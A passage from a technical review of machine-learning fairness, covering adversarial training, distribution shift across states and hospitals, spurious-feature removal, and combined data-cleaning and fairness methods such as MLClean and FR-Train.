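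A newer remedy changes the labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, whereas a soft label might give it 0.8 and share the rest among the other classes. Sharper labels, which give the correct class a higher probability, push the model harder to get that class right. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares using a probability of 0.8 for every class with using 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. The varied labels raised accuracy under attack from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% for the two weakest classes, while the average stayed at about 52%.

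Their full method, ABSLD, uses distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger teacher. ABSLD sharpens the teacher's predictions for classes on which the student is doing badly. Zhao and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks:

| Method | What it varies by class | Average, original pictures | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
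|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Nothing | 84.0% | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | Nothing | 81.5% | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| WAT | Weights | 81.1% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Weights and perturbation sizes | 82.3% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| DAFA | Weights and perturbation sizes | 82.1% | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| RSLAD (distillation) | Nothing | 82.9% | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD (distillation) | Sharpness of labels | 83.0% | 50.3% | 31.0% |

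Much of ABSLD's improvement over standard adversarial training comes from techniques that don't balance classes. TRADES alone, which adds a penalty for any change in prediction between the original and the attacked picture, raised accuracy on the worst class by 9 points. The fairest comparison for ABSLD is with RSLAD, the distillation method it builds on. ABSLD gained 5.5 points on the worst class and lost 1 point of average accuracy, a much better trade-off than Benz and colleagues got from weights alone.

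Two other studies changed how much training data each class supplies. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that optimizing the mix of classes produced large gains for cats and deer and slight losses for some strong classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, studied distillation with artificial pictures when the original data are unavailable. The student model had the same strong and weak classes as the teacher, but the gaps between them were wider. Generating more pictures of weak classes and spreading the attacks more evenly across classes raised the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.4 points.

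None of these methods makes the weak classes safe from attack. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy on attacked images in the worst tenth of classes from 3.7% to only 5.6%.

### From image classes to men and women

Equal accuracy across classes such as cats and cars doesn't imply equal accuracy across protected groups such as men and women. All the images in a class share the same correct label in these experiments, whereas a protected group usually includes people with different correct labels. A model could recognize every occupation equally well on average and still fail more often on photographs of female doctors than of male doctors.

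In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) studied protected groups directly. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on the Adult income data, without sex as a feature. The attack could change six numeric fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, but it did not change categorical fields such as occupation.

They compared ordinary training, PGD training, and PGD training with a limit on the parity gap. The limit applies to predicted probabilities. If $\bar{s}_M$ and $\bar{s}_F$ are the average predicted probabilities for men and women in the attacked training data, training must keep

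$$(\bar{s}_M - \bar{s}_F)^2 \le \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.015$, the two averages can differ by about 12 points. This limit does not strictly apply to the gap in final yes-or-no decisions, which Rivas and Frank measured separately. The table gives their results for that setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, so random guessing scores 50%. The gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage points.

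| Model and training | Balanced accuracy: original / attacked | Parity gap: original / attacked | True-positive gap: original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5% / 64.1% | 19.0 / 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Logistic, PGD | 74.0% / 71.9% | 18.5 / 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Logistic, PGD with limit | 69.1% / 67.3% | 9.1 / 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Network, PGD | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 | 8.7 |
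| Network, PGD with limit | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 | −8.7 |

PGD training raised balanced accuracy under attack by 7.77 points for logistic regression and 11.45 points for the network. The attack widened the parity gap of the ordinary models by about 5 points, and PGD training prevented more than 85% of that increase. It still left the gap on original data near 18 points. Adding the limit roughly halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

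Rivas and Frank report that an earlier study, Sooksatra and Rivas (2021), reached a more pessimistic conclusion, finding that adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds, also on the Adult data. The newer figures are partly consistent with this finding. For logistic regression, PGD training hardly changed the parity gap but widened the true-positive gap from 12.2 to 17.3 points. The true-positive rate fell from 49.4% to 40.2% among women and from 61.6% to 57.6% among men, so the model missed more high earners of both sexes, especially women. The network's true-positive gap barely changed. Whether adversarial training counts as harmful to fairness therefore depends on both the measure and the model.

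### Why the parity limit reversed the other gap

The limit changed which sex had the higher true-positive rate. In both PGD-trained models, the model had recognized a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, and with the limit it recognized a larger share of the women. Rivas and Frank explain how the two measures relate with an identity. Write $p_M$ and $p_F$ for the base rates, here the shares of men and women who earn more than $50,000. Then

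$$\text{parity gap} = p_M(\mathrm{TPR}_M - \mathrm{TPR}_F) + (1-p_M)(\mathrm{FPR}_M - \mathrm{FPR}_F) + (p_M - p_F)(\mathrm{TPR}_F - \mathrm{FPR}_F)$$

If men and women have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, only the last term remains. This is the same conflict between parity and equalized odds that produced the 21-point gap among the 200 job applicants. The group rates that Rivas and Frank published for logistic regression on original data imply base rates of about 31% for men and 11% for women, and the following contributions to the parity gap:

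| Source of the parity gap | PGD training | PGD training with limit |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in true-positive rates | 5.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Difference in false-positive rates | 5.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Difference in base rates | 7.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Total | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |

The limit removed the first two contributions almost entirely, but the base-rate contribution grew slightly. The base-rate contribution can shrink only if the model becomes worse at distinguishing high-earning women from other women. A developer who wants a parity gap well below 8 points must therefore either accept a less informative model for women or lower men's true-positive or false-positive rate below women's.

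With a tighter limit of $\tau = 0.005$, the parity gap of logistic regression under attack fell to 0.25 points, but men's true-positive rate was now 19.9 points lower than women's. Balanced accuracy was 59.0%, below the unprotected model's 64.1%. The network kept a balanced accuracy of 67.0%, with a parity gap of 2.9 points and a true-positive gap of 22.5 points in women's favour. Most of the change came from levelling down, meaning that fewer men were predicted to be high earners. For logistic regression at $\tau = 0.015$, the share predicted to be high earners fell by 8.4 points among men and rose by only 1.0 point among women.

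The identity holds for any dataset, but Rivas and Frank ran each configuration only three times, on one dataset. The true-positive gap typically varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, partly because each test set contained only a few hundred high-earning women. They therefore can't say exactly how tight a limit must be to reverse the gap. In 6 of 24 individual sequences of limits, the gap never reversed.

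The attack in training was also weaker than its nominal maximum of 0.3 standard deviations, because it took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record and so could move a field by at most 0.1. Some attacked records made little sense, since the attack could change a person's years of education without changing their degree. Rivas and Frank also did not test the parity limit without PGD training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the parity limit from the effect of combining the two.

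### When equal accuracy makes attacks easier

Fairness interventions can also weaken robustness. In the two-class example, the cut-off that equalizes error rates has the highest average error under attack, at 17.1%. Equalizing the rates moves the cut-off towards the uniform class, where many examples lie close together, so an attack that shifts examples slightly pushes more of them across the cut-off.

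In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved the general version of this result. For two bell curves with different spreads, the fair and robust cut-offs lie on opposite sides of the most accurate one, within certain limits on the spreads and the attack. The fair cut-off is also closer to the examples, on average, than any other cut-off between the two centres.

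They then trained neural networks on face photographs labelled by ethnicity or age, adding a penalty for differences between groups' average losses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \bar{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \big|\bar{L}_g(\theta) - \bar{L}(\theta)\big|$$

Raising $\lambda$ reduced differences in accuracy between groups, but increased overall errors and moved examples closer to the decision boundary. In the main example, boundary errors were up to 9% larger than without the penalty. Training the same networks adversarially against larger perturbations moved examples away from the boundary again, but caused many more errors on original photographs.

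This evidence has the same limitation as the CIFAR-10 studies, because the groups were also the answers that the networks had to predict. The attacks themselves are better evidence than the distance measure, which is indirect. Tran and colleagues used the difference between a network's two highest predicted probabilities, which also shrinks if the network becomes less confident.

Rivas and Frank's results suggest that the conflict is not universal. When they added the parity limit to PGD training, the share of initially correct predictions that the attack overturned fell from 2.4% to 1.9% for logistic regression and from 3.3% to 3.0% for the network. However, they were enforcing a different kind of fairness, and their models already had protection from PGD training. The effect also differed by sex. For logistic regression, the attack's success rate fell from 3.3% to 2.4% among men but rose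 from 0.7% to 1.1% among women. This fits Cresswell's warning that giving an underrepresented group more influence on a model can make that group more vulnerable to attack.

Classes with equal accuracy can also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example in which a classifier is about equally accurate on three classes, but one of them lies much closer to a decision boundary. In the two-class example, the equal-error cut-off gives both classes an error rate of 9.1% on original inputs, but under attack the rate rises to 20.2% for the uniform class and 13.9% for the varied class. A developer who cares about both fairness and robustness has to measure each group's accuracy under attack as well as on original data.

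Tran and colleagues propose reducing the conflict with a bounded loss. Under many standard losses, an example far on the wrong side of the boundary has an enormous loss, so a few hopeless cases can drag the boundary a long way when the fairness penalty gives their group more influence. The ramp loss stops at 1:

$$L_{\mathrm{ramp}} = \min\{1, \; \max\{0, \; 1 - y f(x)\}\}$$

Here $y$ is 1 or −1 and $f(x)$ is the model's score, whose sign gives the prediction. The cap reduces the loss for an example with $y f(x) = -5$ from 6 to 1. Fair models trained with the ramp loss made fewer errors under attack. The cap should also limit the damage from wrong labels, for the same reason trimmed-loss selection does, but it could likewise keep the model from learning rare examples with correct labels.

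Some interventions can help with both goals, as in the work by Sun and colleagues (2022) that Cresswell cites. The two-class example suggests how, because its goals conflict only when the developer can change nothing but the cut-off. Suppose better photographs or a more informative measurement reduced the varied class's standard deviation from 2 to 1.5. A cut-off of −0.4 would then give both classes the same error rate on original inputs, 5.5%. The average error under attack would be 11.9%, lower than any cut-off could achieve with the original measurements.

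## Whether fairness survives a change of population

Distribution shift can make a model less fair as well as less accurate. A model that treated two groups equally on the developers' own held-out data may treat them unequally in another city, at another hospital or in a later year, even if nobody has changed or attacked it.

### Three ways a population can change

Suppose a company's classifier accepts every applicant who has a degree. In the company's test data, 45 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, have a degree, and 40 of those 45 are qualified. Of the 55 without a degree, 10 are qualified. The true-positive rate is therefore 80% and the false-positive rate 10% in both groups. Because the base rates are also equal, the classifier satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity.

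Later, group B's applicants change while A's stay the same. The change could take three forms:

- Base rates: only 20% of B's applicants are now qualified, instead of 50%. Qualified applicants are as likely to have a degree as before, and so are unqualified ones.
- Inputs: only 24 of B's applicants have a degree, instead of 45. A degree is as good a guide as before, so 89% of the people with one are qualified, and 18% of the people without.
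- The relation between inputs and outcomes: 45 of B's applicants still have a degree, but only 25 of them are qualified, as are 25 of the other 55. This could happen if the job now requires software that is newer than most of B's degrees.

| Change in group B | Positive rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Still equal to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 80% | 10% | 89% | Everything |
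| Base rates | 24% | 80% | 10% | 67% | Equalized odds |
| Inputs | 24% | 61% | 4% | 89% | Predictive parity |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | 45% | 50% | 40% | 56% | Demographic parity |

When the base rate falls, the parity gap grows from 0 to 21 points while equalized odds still holds. When the relation changes, parity still holds, but the classifier rejects half of B's qualified applicants. A company that monitored only its acceptance rates would miss this. It might notice that many of the people it hires from B struggle, but it would never learn how the people it rejected would have done.

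Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved the base-rate case in general. If only base rates change, each group keeps its true- and false-positive rates, so equalized odds carries over exactly. The parity gap follows the same arithmetic as for the 200 applicants: with $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$ at 0.7, every ten-point fall in B's qualified share opens a seven-point gap. A useful classifier can satisfy parity both before and after the change only if the groups' base rates shift in a particular ratio:

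$$\frac{\Delta p_A}{\Delta p_B} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_B - \mathrm{FPR}_B}{\mathrm{TPR}_A - \mathrm{FPR}_A}$$

For the company, that ratio is 1, so both groups' qualified shares would have to move by the same number of points.

A new gap in accuracy is harder to interpret. When B's base rate falls to 20%, the classifier's accuracy for B rises from 85% to 88%, although it treats qualified and unqualified people exactly as before. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even models that perform as well as possible for every group will generally not perform equally well across groups, because the groups' data differ.

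### Across US states and years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from US census surveys to see how much fairness varies between real populations. Each task has 255 versions, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. For the income task, they trained a model on one state and tested it on the other 49, with and without separate decision thresholds that enforced parity between racial groups.

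Accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall unpredictably, and a model that satisfied parity in the state it was trained on could violate it in another. Adjusting thresholds to achieve parity lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

Changes over time mattered much less than differences between places. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their parity gaps hardly changed, whether or not the researchers had corrected them for fairness. This is a mild test, since it covers only four years and national averages can hide opposite changes in different states. The result would fit Asiaee and Aryan's formula if the groups' base rates changed little over those years.

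Ding and colleagues also found that the Adult dataset, which appears in hundreds of fairness papers, poses an unusual prediction problem. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall but at the 89th among women and the 88th among Black people. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting an income below $50,000 for nearly all of them. A simple model was 92.7% accurate for women and 85% accurate overall. When the researchers moved the threshold to about $25,000, achieving parity reduced accuracy considerably more. Results from Adult may therefore not hold even for the same people if the income threshold changes.

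### From one hospital to another

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones.

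They then tested which parts of the data had changed, and found that all of them had. The Colombian patients were older. Even among patients of the same age and sex, some medical conditions were more or less common. The photographs differed too, partly because some Colombian cases included more of them. With all these changes, none of the conditions that would preserve a fairness measure held.

Their second case shows that a fairness correction can make a model less fair in a different population. They took the records of 17,641 patients from general intensive care units, trained a model on 80% of them to predict who would stay longer than three days, and held out 10% for testing. They also tested the model on 10,442 patients from cardiac units at the same hospital. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model was less accurate for patients aged 45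 to 64 than for other ages in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The equalized-odds gap almost vanished in those units, and the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, however, the equalized-odds gap grew from 5 to 16 points and the accuracy gap reached 11.4. The correction helped the age groups for which the model had performed badly in the general units, but different age groups needed help in the cardiac units.

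The largest of these studies is Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using six training methods, including group DRO, and many settings. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, with patients grouped by age, race, sex, or race and sex combined. The main fairness measure was the gap between groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. The researchers then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

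Within the Boston data, several methods nearly closed the fairness gaps with little loss of overall performance. Models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. In the remaining eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98.

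Yang and colleagues explain a gap at a new site by splitting it into the old gap and the difference between the changes each group experienced. If $F$ is an error rate and $\Delta F$ its change between sites, then

$$F_A^{\text{new}} - F_B^{\text{new}} = (F_A - F_B) + (\Delta F_A - \Delta F_B)$$

A model trained on X-rays from Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Almost all of that gap came from the move to Boston, so further reducing the gap at Stanford would have helped little.

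Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model without data from the new hospital, using 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston worked less well than choosing one whose internal representation contained the least information about the patient's group. The best training method, DANN, removes such information by penalizing a model if a second network can predict the group from that representation. The published p-values, some below $10^{-90}$, overstate the certainty because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages instead of the 42 combinations.

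### Larger models and more data

Many newer medical systems build on foundation models, which developers train on large, varied datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. Varied data helps only with the kinds of variation it includes. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a brain-scan model performed about equally well across most groups of patients. The main exceptions were differences between scanner manufacturers on two types of scan, which is consistent with most of the training scans having come from one manufacturer's machines. Such differences could lead to unequal performance across patient groups if the hospitals that serve them buy different scanners.

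*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) tested adapters, which are small networks that developers add to a foundation model. Adapters that improved overall performance did not consistently reduce the gaps between groups. The study used a single dataset, so it does not show whether the same would be true at another hospital.

Collecting data from more places to improve fairness can introduce the same population differences that undermine it. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, added records from other hospitals or departments to the training data of intensive-care models. Fairness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, as did performance, and many intuitive ways of choosing which data to add were unreliable. Adding data and adjusting the trained model's probabilities worked better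 together than either did alone.

### Removing a misleading feature

Another way to prepare for a new population is to remove features that predict the outcome only by coincidence, such as the background in a bird photograph. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that this can lower accuracy even if the removed feature adds no information beyond the other features.

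Suppose the right answer is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, and a misleading feature happens to equal $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = z_3 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, that means a weight of 2 on $z_1$. With $s$, it is cheaper to put a weight of 1 on each of $z_1$ and $s$. The two models then predict

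$$\hat{y}_{\text{without}} = 2z_1, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{with}} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$$

For a person with $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ and $z_3 = 0$, the right answer is 4. The model with $s$ predicts 4 and the model without it predicts 2. For a person with $z_1 = z_3 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, the right answer is again 4, but the model with $s$ predicts 0 and the model without it predicts 2. Removing $s$ therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps one whose members differ mainly in $z_3$.

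Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs. The task was to recognize whether somebody wears lipstick, and the misleading feature was whether they wear earrings. The last column shows a remedy called self-training. The model with the earring feature labels 50,000 extra photographs, and a model without that feature learns from those labels.

| People in the photographs | Share | Accuracy with feature | Accuracy without | Without, plus self-training |
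|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the feature lowered accuracy by one point overall and by 11 points for people who wear both, but raised it by 26 points for the smallest group. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the population the model will be used on. If all four groups were equally common and the accuracy for each stayed the same, the model without the feature would be more accurate overall, at 77.6% compared with 73.3%.

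The losses can also fall on people the removal was meant to protect. When Khani and Liang removed identity words from a classifier of abusive comments, its accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but its accuracy on abusive ones fell by 40. Self-training helped little here, partly because some comments are abusive only towards particular groups and partly because some labels were wrong. All these models learned from at most 1,000 labelled examples. In another of their experiments, the difference between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew.

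### Training for a range of populations

Developers can also require a model to be fair in every population within some range. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, give an example of why this might be needed. A model trained to be fair on the COMPAS data had a parity gap of at most 2 points. The gap was at least 20 points on a reweighted version of the same records, even though the distribution of each individual feature was almost unchanged.

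Their method represents each population as a set of weights $w$ on the training examples. It looks for the model $h$ with the lowest loss under the worst weights, among models whose unfairness stays below a limit $\epsilon$ under all weights in a set $\mathcal{W}$:

$$\min_{h} \; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \sum_i w_i \, L(h; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{gap}_w(h) \le \epsilon \;\text{ for all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

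In the experiments, the resulting models stayed fair under many reweightings of the test data, but models that were more robust in this way were less accurate. The range of allowed weights has to be limited. Otherwise, all of group A's weight could fall on a single accepted person and all of group B's on a single rejected one, which would make the parity gap 100 percentage points. Only a model that treated everybody almost alike could stay fair under every such reweighting.

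Suppose B's qualified share in the hiring company's case could be anything from 20% to 50%, and the company wants a parity gap of at most five points throughout. If A's positive rate is fixed, B's can vary by at most ten points, from five below A's to five above. B's positive rate varies by $0.3 \times (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$ over this range, so the difference between B's true- and false-positive rates can be at most 0.33, less than half of the present 0.7. Equalized odds would not require this reduction if only base rates changed.

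Other methods assume that only the mix of groups changes. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes one of these, Shifty, by Giguere and colleagues. It is for developers who know the future group proportions or can put limits on them. Shifty trains a fair model on one part of the data and uses another part to calculate an upper limit on the model's likely unfairness in the new population. If the limit is too high, Shifty returns no model. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) found that adjusting the training data before fair training gave fairer models than Shifty, with similar or higher accuracy, even when Shifty was given the exact test distribution.

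Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, offer a guarantee that covers every mix of groups without knowing the future one. If B makes up a share $\pi$ of the population and the groups' positive rates are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the overall positive rate is

$$r_A + \pi\,(r_B - r_A)$$

The parity gap is the slope of this line, so a model satisfies parity exactly when its overall positive rate does not depend on the mix of groups. But this guarantee holds only if the people within each group stay the same, so the company could not rely on it if the share of qualified people in B fell.

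### Adjusting the model after the change

A developer who can update the model can adjust its decision rule for each new population instead of finding one rule that works for all of them. Asiaee and Aryan's method estimates each group's new base rate from inputs alone, corrects the model's probabilities, and sets new thresholds for each group to restore parity. For example, if the company now accepts 24% of B's applicants, it can solve $0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.24$ and conclude that 20% of them are qualified.

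That conclusion is right only if nothing but the base rates changed. In the earlier table, the company also accepts 24% of B's applicants when fewer of them have degrees, but in that case 35% are qualified. The company would need to see some outcomes to be sure which change had occurred.

On the Adult data, the method cut the parity gap from 18.9 to 1.3 points and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the groups' base rates had moved closer together, it cut the gap from 14.9 to 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by only half a point. The researchers resampled the data so that only base rates changed, which favours the method. In a test on artificial data, restoring parity widened the equalized-odds gap from about 3 points to 15.

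Developers still have to notice that something has changed. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes an audit before release that calculates the worst unfairness a model could show in any population within a chosen distance of the training data. *KAISEN* (2026) instead tracks the gap between patient groups after release, using a method from industrial quality control that adds up small deviations until their total sets off an alarm. The paper calls this an initial probe and says little earlier work has applied such methods to fairness in clinical AI. Tracking error rates also requires knowing the outcomes. A hospital predicting length of stay may have them within days, but a lender may have to wait years to learn who repaid.

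## Methods that pursue the goals together

Some methods try to handle bad data and unfairness together. Rivas and Frank combined a parity constraint with protection against altered inputs, but most combined methods deal with wrong or poisoned training data. Some of these run cleaning and fairness correction in a carefully chosen order, while others adjust both throughout training.

### MLClean: why reweighting comes last

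Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019), in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, proposed MLClean, which prepares a table of data in three steps. Sanitization removes records that an attacker may have planted. Cleaning merges duplicates. Bias mitigation then reweights the remaining records so that each group has the same weighted share of positive labels. Their example has six records for predicting who has a high income:

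| Name | Sex | Age | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | M | 20 | Yes |
| Joe | M | 20 | No |
| Joseph | M | 20 | No |
| Sally | F | 30 | Yes |
| Sally | F | 40 | No |
| Sally | F | 300 | Yes |

Joe and Joseph are the same man, and the age of 300 is impossible. One of the three men's records shows a high income, compared with two of the three women's. Suppose a developer reweights before cleaning the data, raising John's weight from 1 to 4 so that the men's weighted share is 4/6, the same as the women's. If the developer then deletes the 300-year-old woman's record and merges Joe and Joseph into one record with a weight of 1, the shares become 4/5 for men and 1/2 for women. The original 33-point gap in women's favour has become a 30-point gap in men's favour. If the developer cleans first, two men and two women remain, and one of each has a high income, so no reweighting is needed.

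The order matters because the right weights depend on which records remain, whereas changing John's weight doesn't affect whether Joe and Joseph are duplicates.

Tae and colleagues planted poisoned records and duplicates in census income data and German credit data, then trained a linear model. The parity ratio compares the two groups' positive rates, so 1 means demographic parity:

| Steps, in order | Census: accuracy / parity ratio | German credit: accuracy / parity ratio |
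|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% / 0.048 | 62.8% / 0.650 |
| Sanitization only | 79.1% / 0.095 | 66.7% / 0.764 |
| Merging duplicates only | 71.9% / 0.048 | 58.5% / 0.718 |
| Reweighting only | 73.1% / 0.400 | 61.4% / 1.005 |
| Reweighting, sanitization, merging | 78.6% / 0.375 | 66.2% / 0.831 |
| Sanitization, merging, reweighting | 78.0% / 0.684 | 65.7% / 0.874 |

On the census data, reweighting last instead of first raised the parity ratio from 0.375 to 0.684 and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Reweighting first was slightly less fair than reweighting alone, presumably because the later steps removed records that the weights depended on. The order mattered much less on the German data, where the model was already fairly close to parity. Tae and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

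MLClean uses the last order in the table but saves time by combining the first two steps. It sorts the records into clusters, discards those that fit no cluster, and looks for duplicates only within each cluster. This cut the running time on the census data from 392 to 179 seconds without changing the results.

If the clustering step discards a small group's unusual records, reweighting afterwards can't restore them. It can only give more influence to the group's more typical members. The choice between deleting and repairing a record also affects the weights. If the developer decides that 300 is a typing error for 30, two of the three women still have high incomes, and John's weight has to rise to 2. Tae and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell an honest error from an attack. They suggest checking whether removing the record drastically changes the model's accuracy.

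### FR-Train: two discriminators and a clean sample

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) begins with an example of how poisoning can hurt a fair model more than an ordinary one. A bank scores five men and five women and approves everyone above a cut-off. Four of the men and two of the women would repay. The ordinary classifier uses the most accurate cut-off, which approves exactly those six. The fair classifier uses a cut-off that approves men and women at the same rate. An attacker then relabels two of the men who would repay as defaulters. After retraining, accuracy on the true labels falls from 100% to 90% for the ordinary classifier and from 80% to 60% for the fair one.

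FR-Train trains three networks together. The first is the classifier. The second, a fairness discriminator, sees the classifier's prediction and tries to guess the person's group. The third, a robustness discriminator, sees records from two sources: training records with the classifier's predictions as their labels, and records from a small validation set with labels known to be correct. It tries to guess the source. The classifier's settings $\theta$ minimize a sum of three terms:

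$$\min_{\theta} \; L_1 + \lambda_1 L_2 + \lambda_2 L_3$$

$L_1$ is the ordinary loss on the training labels. $L_2$ measures how much the predictions reveal about group membership, and $L_3$ measures how easily the robustness discriminator can tell the two sources apart. The settings $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much fairness and robustness count.

For demographic parity, $L_2$ is the mutual information between the prediction and the group:

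$$L_2 = \max_{D} \sum_{g} P(G=g)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log D_g(\hat{Y}) \mid G=g\big] + H(G)$$

Here $D_g(\hat{Y})$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to group $g$ given the prediction, and $H(G)$ is the entropy of the groups, which is constant. If the predictions contain no information about group, the best discriminator outputs each group's share of the population, and $L_2$ is zero. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the classifier accepted 45% of group A and 24% of group B. The best discriminator would assign a 65% probability to A after an acceptance and 42% after a rejection, so $L_2$ would be about 0.025, and training would push it towards zero.

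$L_3$ has the same form. If training on poisoned labels makes the classifier reject men who would repay, its predictions for those men will differ from the validation labels of similar men, and the discriminator can learn to detect the difference. FR-Train also uses the discriminator's output to give more weight to training records that resemble the clean sample.

The experiments flipped labels within one group, amounting to 10% of the training data. The clean sample was 5% as large as the training set. These are the results on the poisoned data:

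| Method | COMPAS: accuracy / parity ratio | Adult: accuracy / parity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63.1% / 0.45 | 81.9% / 0.19 |
| Fairness discriminator only (adversarial debiasing) | 57.0% / 0.81 | 56.3% / 0.76 |
| Robust reweighting, then adversarial debiasing | 57.3% / 0.82 | 64.7% / 0.83 |
| Robust reweighting, then a fairness penalty | 64.5% / 0.56 | 78.0% / 0.82 |
| Label bias correction (a fairness-only method) | 67.1% / 0.84 | 79.2% / 0.76 |
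| FR-Train | 67.0% / 0.85 | 80.9% / 0.85 |

The two sequential methods in the table also used the clean sample, so FR-Train's better results on Adult weren't due only to extra data. On COMPAS, however, label bias correction did equally well without any clean data. When Roh and colleagues repeated FR-Train with ten random seeds, its average accuracy on COMPAS was 65.3%, slightly below the single result for label bias correction.

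A developer with mostly doubtful data may have no clean sample either. Roh and colleagues paid online workers to judge from each person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 or would reoffend, and averaged up to 11 answers for each. FR-Train did almost as well with these labels as with the true ones (67.0% versus 67.4% accuracy on COMPAS). This is surprising because the workers were only about as accurate as a trained logistic regression, which was right about 66% of the time on COMPAS, so roughly a third of the supposedly clean labels there were wrong.

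### Selecting low-loss examples under group caps

In 2021, the same team proposed a method that needs no clean sample and changes only which examples the model trains on. It modifies trimmed-loss selection, which had widened the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS, by capping each group's share of the selected examples.

Let $L_i$ be the loss of example $i$, $L_{\max}$ the highest loss in the data, and $\tau$ the share of labels that are correct. Set $p_i = 1$ if the method selects example $i$ and $p_i = 0$ otherwise. The cap $\lambda_{y,g}$ is the largest share of the selected examples with label $y$ that may come from group $g$. The method looks for

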